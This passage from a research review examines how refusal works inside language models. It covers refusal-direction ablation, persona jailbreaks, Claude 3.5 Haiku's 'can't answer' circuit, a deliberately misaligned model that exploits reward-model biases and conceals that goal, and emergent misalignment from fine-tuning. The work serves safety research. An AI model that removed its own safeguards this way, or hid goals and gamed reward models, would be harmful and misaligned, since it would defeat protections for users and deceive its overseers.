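The written reasoning may matter more. When Reblitz-Richardson altered it to support the opposite decision, GPT-OSS-20B refused all seven harmless requests and complied with six of ten harmful ones that it normally refused (five of ten in a repeat). If the model can still change its decision while it reasons, a direction measured at any one moment may not capture the whole decision. Refusal would then be hard to remove with a single vector, but that would not make the model especially safe.

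### Many contributors to one signal

OLMo-3-7B shows that refusal can be easy to remove even when many components contribute to it. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head added to the refusal direction, beyond what it added to other directions. The strongest head supplied 11.7 percent of the heads' total, the top ten supplied 45 percent, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. MLPs contributed 38 percent of everything written to the direction. Removing that one direction still cut refusals of harmful requests from 57.5 percent to zero, because the heads all contribute to the same signal.

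Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, counted edges instead of heads. An edge is the contribution that one component's output makes to a later component's input. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 260,956 candidate edges lie upstream of the point where they measured the refusal direction. After removing the direction, they rebuilt 99 percent of the signal along it with a connected set of 699 edges, or 0.27 percent of the candidates.

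The behavioral test used a separate set of edges, the 3,000 with the highest scores (about 1.1 percent), and the model replied freely to 64 harmful requests.

| Condition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 93.8% |
| Only the 3,000 edges keep their normal values | 95.3% |
| The 3,000 edges lose their normal values | 20.3% |
| Refusal direction removed throughout | 6.3% |

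The selected edges were enough to maintain refusal, and most refusals disappeared without them. Removing random sets of the same size barely changed the model's internal refusal score. When the researchers removed the selected edges but restored activations along the refusal direction alone, the model regained 94 percent of the lost score. In this model, then, refusal passes through a small share of the network, and one direction carries nearly all of it.

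The search behind these figures replaced the normal values of some edges with values from a run in which the refusal direction was missing. It therefore looked for whatever feeds that direction and would have missed a mechanism that bypasses it, although the 6.3 percent in the last row suggests that any such mechanism has little effect. The search also returns only one high-scoring set of edges, and there may be others. Still, any backup outside this set was too weak to preserve most refusals.

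The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B may be a real difference between the models. It could also come from the methods, since none of these studies traced edges in GPT-OSS-20B.

### One direction, several edits

A direction's apparent importance also depends on how researchers remove it. The edit that eliminated refusal in OLMo-3 changed the model's weights. When Reblitz-Richardson instead deleted the refusal direction from the activations at a single layer, the refusal rate rose from 62 to 78 percent. Of 100 harmful requests, the model newly refused 33 and newly complied with 17, all in coherent text. Removing five random directions changed no decisions. A researcher who ran only this experiment might have reported that OLMo-3 has no direction whose removal stops refusal.

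Llama-3.1-8B poses the same problem. The weight edit that eliminated refusals in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B only lowered them from 90 to 47.5 percent in Llama. It also reduced accuracy on moral-judgment questions from 75 to 60 percent, whereas removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75 percent. At half strength, the edit lowered accuracy by 8 points without reducing refusals. In Llama, the refusal direction seems to overlap with what the model uses to judge right and wrong.

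But a small replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B had a very different result. The model complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests when the refusal direction from the most influential layer was removed everywhere. It also complied with 97 when each layer's own direction was removed from that layer, and with 98 when this was done in every layer except the most influential one.

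The experiment shows that the removal works without touching the most influential layer, but it doesn't show that refusal is redundant across layers. Redundancy would require some intact layer to keep the model refusing by itself, and here the model complied even though the most influential layer was intact. Because the residual stream is a running total, removals in later layers can delete whatever the untouched layer added. The result fits a single signal that many layers pass along at least as well as it fits many independent signals.

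*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) found that, in other models, using one direction per layer removed more refusal than using a single direction. With one direction per layer, the nine models tested still refused 8 percent of harmful prompts on average. So the failure of three directions tried separately in GPT-OSS-20B doesn't rule out that a small set would work together.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that whether the newer one resisted the removal of refusal depended on the pair, the method and the search budget, not on its generation alone.

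### Deflection in Gemma-2-9B

A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily comply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* used a second model to sort Gemma-2-9B's replies into refusals, deflections and other replies. A deflection changes the subject or the framing without explicitly refusing. The prompts were harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. For each kind, the researchers ablated 250 features associated with it.

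| Prompts and place of ablation | Refusal / deflection / neither, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model, mid-network | 65 / 35 / 0% | 40 / 50 / 10% |
| Harmful requests, mid-network | 100 / 0 / 0% | 70 / 5 / 25% |
| Harmful requests, late in the network | 100 / 0 / 0% | 75 / 15 / 10% |

On questions about the model, most of the lost refusals became deflections. The same was true of harmful requests when the ablation was late in the network. When it was mid-network, most of the lost refusals of harmful requests were replaced by replies that neither refused nor deflected. Deflection is therefore a common result of ablation but not a dependable safeguard. Each row covers 20 prompts, so a single reply changes a result by 5 percentage points.

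The result depended heavily on the measure. Refusals on questions about the model fell from 100 to 35 percent according to a classifier that looked for refusal phrases and counted the original deflections as refusals. Compliance, which a judge rated from 0 to 5, rose by an average of only 0.20, within the margin of error. The model had mostly changed how it declined, much as Qwen3-4B did when it lost its 50 template neurons.

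The two groups of features were also fairly specific. Ablating the harm features lowered refusals of harmful requests to 55 percent by the phrase count and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Ablating the other group left refusals of harmful requests at 95 percent. Refusal in Gemma-2-9B is therefore spread over partly separate mechanisms that handle different topics. This spread doesn't provide redundancy, because an attacker interested in only one topic would have to defeat only one mechanism.

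### Why patching and ablation disagree

Copying an activation from one run into another, or *patching*, can make a component look decisive when ablating it changes almost nothing, as happened with Frank's gate head in Phi-4-mini. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains the mismatch for an idealized network in which components add up to a decision score $s$. If a component's activation is $a$ on the current request and $a'$ on the request it is patched from, and $\beta$ is how strongly the component affects the score, then

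$$\Delta s_{\text{patch}} = \beta\,(a' - a), \qquad \Delta s_{\text{ablate}} = -\beta\, a$$

A patch measures how much the component differs between two requests. An ablation measures how much it contributes to one of them.

Khemais gives a numerical example that can be adapted to refusal. Suppose a model refuses when its score is above zero. The score has a constant of -0.5, and each of three components adds 0.5 on a harmful request and subtracts 1 on a harmless one, with $\beta$ equal to 1. The harmful request scores +1, so the model refuses it.

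- Patching one component from the harmless request changes its contribution from +0.5 to -1. The score falls by 1.5, to -0.5, and the model complies.
- Ablating one component changes its contribution from +0.5 to 0. The score falls by 0.5, to +0.5, and the model still refuses.
- Ablating all three brings the score to -0.5, and the model complies.

Patching would make each component appear to control refusal, while ablating them one at a time would make none appear to matter. Both measurements are correct. Patching reverses a component's effect, which is a larger change than removing it. The mismatch can occur without a backup component that becomes active after damage, so it isn't evidence of self-repair.

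Ablation can also reveal a component that patching misses. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score on every request, harmful or harmless. Patching it between harmful and harmless requests changes nothing, because $a'$ equals $a$, but ablating it lowers the score by 3. A component that carries a cautious default would behave this way, so researchers who only patch could miss it.

Khemais found the first mismatch in a small transformer trained on an artificial lookup task. Patching a single site changed 85 percent of the decisions, but ablating the weights that feed it left 57 percent of the answers correct. The formulas are less reliable when components interact. For example, removing an attention head also changes what the next MLP receives, and across 39 ablations the theory's predictions got worse as this interaction grew. None of these experiments concerned refusal, but the arithmetic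 applies wherever contributions are roughly additive.

### Testing for diffuse and redundant refusal

A failed attempt to remove refusal is evidence that refusal is spread through a model only if researchers know the method could have succeeded. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test that could not have succeeded. It measured how much of a direction lay within the part of OLMo-3's activations that represents moral content. At the point where the model decides whether to refuse, known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set by random directions. A low score for the refusal direction would therefore have been uninformative. A comparable check for removal experiments is to run the same procedure on a model in which it is known to work.

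A small sample can also miss an edit's effect. If an edit changes none of 20 refusals, the true share it changes could still be as high as about 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Researchers also need to sort the replies into refusals, deflections, coherent compliance and gibberish, because a fall in refusals alone could mean a rise in any of the last three.

Distinguishing diffuse from redundant refusal then takes three kinds of removal, each compared with random removals of the same size.

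| If refusal is | Remove one part | Remove all the parts | Keep only one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized in one part | Refusal fails if it is that part | Refusal fails | Refusal survives if it is that part |
| Diffuse | Refusal survives | Refusal fails | Refusal fails |
| Redundant | Refusal survives | Refusal fails | Refusal survives |

Researchers can't distinguish the last two rows by removing one part at a time or by removing every part. They can do so only by keeping one part and disabling the others. The same test would show whether training for redundancy, as Coalson and Hong propose, had worked.

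Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's work on sycophancy shows how much the last column can add. They found 9,776 edges whose removal cut the model's sycophancy score from about 82 to 20 out of 100. Keeping only those edges gave a score of 27, so they were not enough to produce the behavior at its usual level. It took about 100,000 edges to preserve most of the behavior, which gave a score of 75 on a larger set of questions where the normal score was 81.

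Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on GPT-OSS-20B fill in only the first column, for three candidate directions. Refusal in that model could be diffuse, redundant, or localized in something none of the three directions captured.

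## The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the chat models described so far comply with harmful requests once their refusal signal is gone. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku's default is to say it can't answer a question, and it answers only when other features suppress that default. This is the clearest known case of a cautious default that developers didn't deliberately design, although it deals with missing knowledge rather than harmful requests.

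The default seems to come from post-training. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". Batkin is an unknown name, but a model trained to continue text has to name some sport. When they asked the Assistant, the character that post-training teaches the model to play, which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and wrote that it had no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

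### From a name to an answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology with a *replacement model*, which imitates Haiku but uses 30 million features in place of MLP neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognizable meaning. The researchers mapped which features influenced the first word of the reply, then tested the map by changing those features in Haiku itself.

When the model is asked about Batkin, one pathway runs from features about sports toward naming a sport, and a stronger one leads to the apology. The stronger pathway depends on "can't answer" features, which are active when the Assistant questions a user's premise or reports that it lacks information. Two groups of features activate them. One group is active in conversations with the Assistant, whatever the user asks. The other group, the "unknown name" features, responds to "Michael Batkin" and to first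 names in general, so the model seems to treat names as unfamiliar until something overrides this.

Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the default "can't answer" features, allowing Haiku to answer "Basketball".

The release gate in the toy example can be adapted to this circuit. Let $b$ be the push toward declining from the general Assistant features, $u$ the push from the unknown-name features and $k$ the suppression from the known-entity and known-answer features. The total push toward declining is

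$$C = b + u - k$$

As before, the model declines whenever the total $C$ is above zero. Suppose $b$ is always 2. If Batkin's name gives $u = 1$ and $k = 0$, then $C$ is 3 and the model declines. If Jordan's name gives $u = 0$ and $k = 4$, then $C$ is -2 and the model answers. These numbers are invented, and the real circuit has many more parts.

### What the interventions did

Amplifying the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that the model gave chess "quite consistently".

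The reverse intervention was less successful. Suppressing the known-answer features removes the release signal, so Haiku should have declined the Jordan question. Instead, it sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", though the request for a one-word answer may have limited what it could write. Activating the unknown-name features on the same question was not enough to make Haiku decline either. The interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism, so it isn't clear how localized the default is.

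Haiku's response to an ordinary question, without any intervention, is also evidence that declining is the default. When the researchers asked about a little-known scientist, none of the known-answer features they had identified were active, and Haiku declined.

However, the unknown-name features were active on that question, so the default didn't act alone. The evidence also comes from a few prompts, chosen from the roughly one in four that the method explained to the researchers' satisfaction. Anthropic describes the default as applying to any question, but a few questions about people can't show that it does.

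### A familiar name without the fact

The little-known scientist was Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors. Haiku replied that it couldn't name a paper by him with confidence. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write.

Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer. Activating the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batson question made the model invent an answer, and stronger activation increased the effect.

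In the sum above, Karpathy's name might give $u = 0$ and $k = 2.5$. The total is then -0.5, just low enough for the model to answer. Reducing $k$ to 1 raises the total to 1, and the model declines. Because the name is familiar, $k$ can be high even if the model can't recall any of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the features reflect what the model actually knows or a guess based on familiarity, and the Karpathy case suggests a guess.

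This kind of hallucination occurs when the model mistakenly suppresses its "can't answer" default. It then has to produce a title, and it picks a plausible one. The default therefore works best for unfamiliar names and worst for partly familiar ones, for which a wrong answer is also more likely to sound right.

### Harmful requests in the same model

Haiku handles harmful requests the other way around. It will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Here, features for the specific danger activate general "harmful request" features, which trigger the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that were consistently influential across 200 varied harmful prompts. These features fell into loose groups, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no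 detector.

The features for specific dangers are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones are active mostly in conversations with the Assistant. As in the open models, recognition of harm seems to come from pretraining. The researchers suggest that post-training then combines many separate kinds of harm into one concept of a harmful request.

This mechanism fails when its signal is missing. In one test, a user hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle. Haiku spelled out the name letter by letter without combining the letters into the concept, so the harmful-request features stayed mostly inactive. The model began to answer and objected only in its next sentence. When the researchers activated a feature for the dangerous request earlier in the reply, the harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately.

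One model can therefore have both arrangements. Haiku invents facts when its known-answer features activate by mistake, and it helps with harm when its harmful-request features fail to activate. The "can't answer" default doesn't make up for the lack of a default against harm, because if Haiku knows the answer to a dangerous question, its known-answer features would presumably suppress that default as usual, leaving only the harmful-request features to stop it from answering.

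### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested the models on basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They found one direction that was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another that was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

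The directions came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, before any post-training, yet they also affected the chat model. Steering toward "unknown" made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering toward "known" reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. Editing the weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training repurposed a signal already present in the base model.

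The unknown direction may also interfere with recall. Certain attention heads normally retrieve facts about an entity from the position of its name, and steering toward "unknown" reduced their attention to that position, even for known entities.

Gemma has similar parts to Haiku, but probably not the same default. When it lost the signal for unknown entities, it answered, as expected if declining is a gated exception. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found that without intervention the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined only 33 percent of 400 questions about unknown entities, so it usually guesses when a name is unfamiliar.

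Che and Li also question how much Gemma ordinarily uses these features. Steering raised the share of declined questions from 33 to 79 percent, but the added vector was about twice the size of the residual stream. When they set the unknown feature to a high value within its natural range on a new set of questions, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. They then copied the feature's values from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12 percent of the normal difference in how often the model declined, also within the margin of error. In a control experiment, moving the refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 percentage points, so the method can detect an effect.

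Haiku's features may have the same problem, since the interventions on them also had to be unusually strong. But a weak result for one feature doesn't mean that familiarity is irrelevant. Che and Li also tested the direction given by the difference in means between known and unknown entities, which captures more of the activations than one feature does. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the "unknown" value into questions about known entities reproduced 89 percent of the difference, but copying the "known" value into questions about unknown entities removed only 7 percent. Llama may have other signals that keep it declining when this one is gone. In Gemma the figures were 27 and 61 percent, so the direction was closer to necessary than to sufficient.

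### Recognition without abstention

Models often answer questions that their own activations mark as unanswerable. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied math and coding questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of -540 degrees, which is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated these questions from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.939. (AUC is the probability that a random impossible question scores higher than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance.)

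The average cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction for harmful requests was only 0.087, and it was also low in the base models. Du and Hu call this a routing failure, meaning the signal exists but isn't connected to the trained refusal mechanism. The signal can still influence replies, since adding it to answerable questions made Mistral-7B treat them as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did.

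The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations perfectly separated invented places such as Norlandia from real ones. They built two directions for this distinction, which had cosines of 0.12 and -0.06 with a direction that produces refusals. Adding the second made the model fabricate more. But when they built detection and control directions independently, the cosines were close to chance even for behaviors that are easy to steer. The cosine between two directions can't establish whether one signal drives the other, so the steering results matter more.

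Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at how the decision builds up inside ten open models from five families. For each question, they took the score $z$ of the likeliest word to begin an answer and subtracted the score of the likeliest word to begin an admission of ignorance:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that a model leans toward answering, which the models did on an average of 27 percent of unanswerable questions. The push toward answering built up over the first 80 percent of the network, even on questions that the models went on to decline. The push toward declining came mainly after that and was often too weak to make $\Delta$ negative. Doubt therefore has to overcome an earlier push toward answering in these models, whereas Haiku declines by default unless familiarity overrides it.

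The researchers traced the decision to a median of 5.2 percent of each model's components. Some of these favored answering more strongly on answerable questions, as a release signal would. If declining were the default, removing those components should have made the models decline more often. Instead, 31.7 percent of decisions flipped from declining to answering and only 3.4 percent flipped the other way.

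That is evidence against a cautious default in these models, but the search, like patching, could miss a component that carries a default, because it selected components whose contributions differed between answerable and unanswerable questions. The models also leaned toward declining 32 percent of the answerable questions. Neither set of questions focused on unfamiliar names, so Haiku might behave much like the other models on these questions.

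### Shared machinery for two kinds of refusal

Haiku's two mechanisms have different triggers, but both kinds of refusal tend to begin with an apology, and other models seem to produce the two kinds partly in the same way. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched requests for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Each set had a request that the model couldn't answer, one that it shouldn't answer and an acceptable version of each. For instance, a request might be for the phone number of a fictional person, or of a real person whose privacy the model should protect.

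The researchers tested three chat models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at their most similar point. A classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The two kinds diverged sharply only in the last layers, where one favored words about availability and uncertainty and the other favored words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues infer that a model first decides to refuse and then specifies the reason.

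The similarity above 0.7 that Son and colleagues found and the 0.087 that Du and Hu found measure different things. Son and colleagues kept only requests that all six models refused, so their directions include the decision to refuse. Du and Hu isolated the recognition of impossible questions, which the models often went on to answer. Both results would make sense if separate detectors fed a partly shared refusal mechanism, and the detectors for unanswerable questions were less reliably connected to it. Damage to the shared part could then make a model more willing both to help with harm and to invent facts, though neither study tested this.

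### Could caution about harm work the same way?

Haiku's "can't answer" default works because familiarity with a subject turns it off. Pretraining produces this signal as a by-product, and it roughly tracks whether the model knows the answer. Pretraining produces no similar signal for harmlessness. Many dangerous subjects are famous, so a default that turned off for familiar subjects would let the model share the dangerous knowledge it has learned best.

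Refusing by default adds protection only if the model needs positive evidence that a request is harmless before it answers. If it answers whenever its harm detector detects no harm, the default works the same way as a gated exception, because the model will still answer any harmful request the detector misses.

One candidate is similarity to requests the model has learned to answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that, as questions became less familiar, models increasingly gave the kinds of response that fine-tuning had paired with unfamiliar examples. Training a model to refuse some unusual requests might therefore make refusal its default for other unusual requests. However, the experiments used factual questions, and nobody knows whether the result applies to harmful requests. Such a model would over-refuse, as release gates usually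 do, and would still fail to refuse dangerous requests that look ordinary, such as the cleaning advertisement.

A mistake would also do more harm. When the default is wrongly overridden for Batkin, the user gets a made-up sport, because the model has no fact to give. When it is wrongly overridden for a dangerous request, the user may get accurate instructions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, studied withheld knowledge by telling models to hide the answer to a two-choice question that they could answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying activations from an answering run at a single position produced the correct answer every time. Copying from a refusing run at a single position never restored the refusal, while copying at three positions restored it in 84 percent of cases. These refusals came from an instruction in the prompt, though, and a default built in by training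 might be harder to override.

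## Traits tied to the Assistant character

The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active by default because general features for the Assistant feed into them. Training can attach other traits, including harmful ones, to the Assistant in the same way. The signal behind such a trait is present in every conversation.

### A hidden goal that is always active

The clearest example is a model that Marks and colleagues deliberately made misaligned. Developers often train models using scores from a second model, called a *reward model*, which can have odd biases. The researchers trained their model on text about a fictional study that listed such biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit listed biases it had not been trained to exploit, such as a supposed bias toward poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Training also penalized any mention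 of the biases, so the model did not reveal its goal of exploiting them when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature inside this model that represented the biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the fictional study or its biases came up. But when the researchers formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations between a human and an assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without that formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Five related features were active in 19 to 100 percent of the conversations and at most 3 percent of the plain versions.

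These features receive direct input from features that respond to the conversation format. Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning created this link because tying the concept of the biases to the Assistant character was the simplest way to learn the goal. They inferred this from the finished model, but it would explain why the features are active even when no bias is relevant.

The bias features are constantly active, but they don't make the model behave oddly all the time because they work together with features for the topic. They promote the extra verse when combined with poetry features, and reminders to vote or call 911 when combined with law features. The disposition is a default, but each of its effects depends on the context. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48 to 12 percent. After a list of law schools, the share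 of replies that mentioned 911 fell from 42 to 6 percent, and the share that mentioned voting fell from 56 percent to zero.

The biased behavior had sources besides the goal. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", because one bias on the list favored chocolate in recipes. Steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but those features had contributed only weakly to the original answer. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, promoted chocolate more strongly. Negative steering goes further than switching a feature off, so switching off the bias features might not have changed the answer. The model had practiced this bias in training, so it seems to have learned it both as a habit and as part of a general goal.

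### How models represent the Assistant

If traits attach to the Assistant, it matters how a model represents that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. A model's *Assistant axis*, $v$, is its mean activation when it answered as itself minus its mean activation when it answered in those roles.

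This axis closely matched the main way the roles differed. The Assistant was near one end, close to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and characters such as ghosts and bards were near the other. The axis also had some meaning before post-training. When the researchers steered two base models toward the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants.

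In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break the Assistant character down into features in Gemma-3-4B. They compared the model's ordinary replies with its replies as a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and with stories it wrote. The four roleplay characters kept many of the Assistant's traits. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 percent of replies from the Assistant and from each character. In stories, all but one of the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active at most 2.2 percent of the time. A role therefore seems to add to the Assistant without replacing it, whereas a character in a story mostly lacks the Assistant's traits. Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings in Llama-3.1-8B.

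The researchers also found two features that help separate the Assistant's detached style from immersed, theatrical speech. One was active in 4.3 percent of ordinary conversations and 23 percent of conversations in which the user expressed stress. Steering against these features restored the Assistant's usual manner. In this model, the Assistant is the default and immersion is closer to an exception that needs a trigger, which a user can supply by accident. The study did not measure whether immersed replies were more harmful.

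### Does staying in character keep a model safe?

Lu and colleagues found that, without an attack, their three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 percent of harmful questions. Attacks that assigned the model a harmful persona raised this to between 65 and 89 percent. Steering the models toward the Assistant reduced the rate substantially, mostly because they redirected the conversation toward something harmless rather than refusing more often.

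Models also drifted away from the Assistant when nobody was attacking them. Conversations about coding and writing kept them close to it, but therapy-like conversations and conversations about the nature of AI moved them away. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The further a model was from the Assistant, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone didn't determine the result, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

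To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for how far the residual stream extends along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the stream's current extent along it. If $\tau$ is 3 and the extent is 1, the formula adds 2. If the extent is 5, it changes nothing. In the two models the researchers tested, this *activation capping* cut harmful answers to persona attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four capability tests. That still leaves many failures, since cutting an 80 percent attack success rate by 60 percent leaves 32 percent. They also used these tests to choose the best settings, so the results might be somewhat worse on new tests.

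Capping can only keep a model in the character that training produced. In the hidden-goal model, the goal was part of the Assistant character itself, so keeping that model in character would presumably preserve the goal.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. A model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on its previous position, so a model that had moved away from the Assistant could also return. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a criminal and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, it moved back toward the Assistant and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

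### Narrow training, broad change

Drift ends with the conversation, but fine-tuning can change the character itself. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. About 20 percent of the model's answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

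Training on secure code did not have this effect. On the standard questions, training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent mattered, not just the code.

The models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with them did not become broadly misaligned. Refusal and the Assistant's general disposition can therefore fail separately, and a developer who tested only refusals could miss a serious change in the character.

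The change can also reach preferences that the training data never mentions. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used coin-flip choices to test for a preference for harmless tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on bad financial or sports advice reversed this preference, and bad medical advice erased it. The preference weakened greatly in Qwen 2.5 14B but only modestly in Qwen 2.5 32B. Larger models may therefore be more stable by this measure, whereas Betley and colleagues report that misaligned answers generally become more common as models get larger or more capable. The two measures may capture different parts of the change.

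### A new character or an ordinary generalization?

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character the model learned in pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning. Features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas became stronger, while features for safety and the Assistant's identity became weaker. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62 percent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

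*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that four unrelated kinds of harmful data share a small group of directions that were already present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers. This suggests that a few directions can control a disposition that affects behavior on many topics.

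Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on more distant prompts, with an average correlation of -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses the best layer for each combination, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. When the researchers told models to act evil, the average correlation was close to zero.

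They also found that directions for misalignment don't always transfer between datasets. In one Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was -0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3 percent.

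These results are compatible with a change in the Assistant's disposition that is strongest on prompts similar to the training data and weaker on less similar ones. They are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil character in every context. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another contributing cause, which is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

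### Why training favors the general solution

Narrow data leaves open how far a change should spread. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is

$$T(x) = c + d \cdot m(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for everything else. Training on bad medical advice might require $T$ to rise by 3 on medical questions. Raising the constant $c$ by 3 makes the model more harmful on every topic, which is the general solution. Raising $d$ by 3 affects only medicine, which is the narrow one. Both fit the data equally well, because $m$ is 1 in every example.

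Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general solution. To get the narrow one, the researchers had to penalize the model for changing its behavior on other topics. The general solution was more efficient, meaning it fitted the training data better for a given size of weight change. It was also more stable, meaning its fit held up better under small disturbances to the weights.

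In the toy formula, the two solutions are equally easy to learn. In a real network, the general solution may be easier to learn because pretraining has already produced directions for harmful characters, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen them. A narrow solution also has to connect the harmful behavior to one topic and keep it out of the rest. The reward-model biases in the hidden-goal model may have become attached to the Assistant for a similar reason.

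### When a bad disposition becomes a gated one

Developers rarely train on harmful data alone. Adding harmless examples from other topics changes the toy calculation, because raising $c$ now makes the model worse on those examples, while raising $d$ does not. Training should then favor the narrow solution, which puts the harmful behavior behind a gate.

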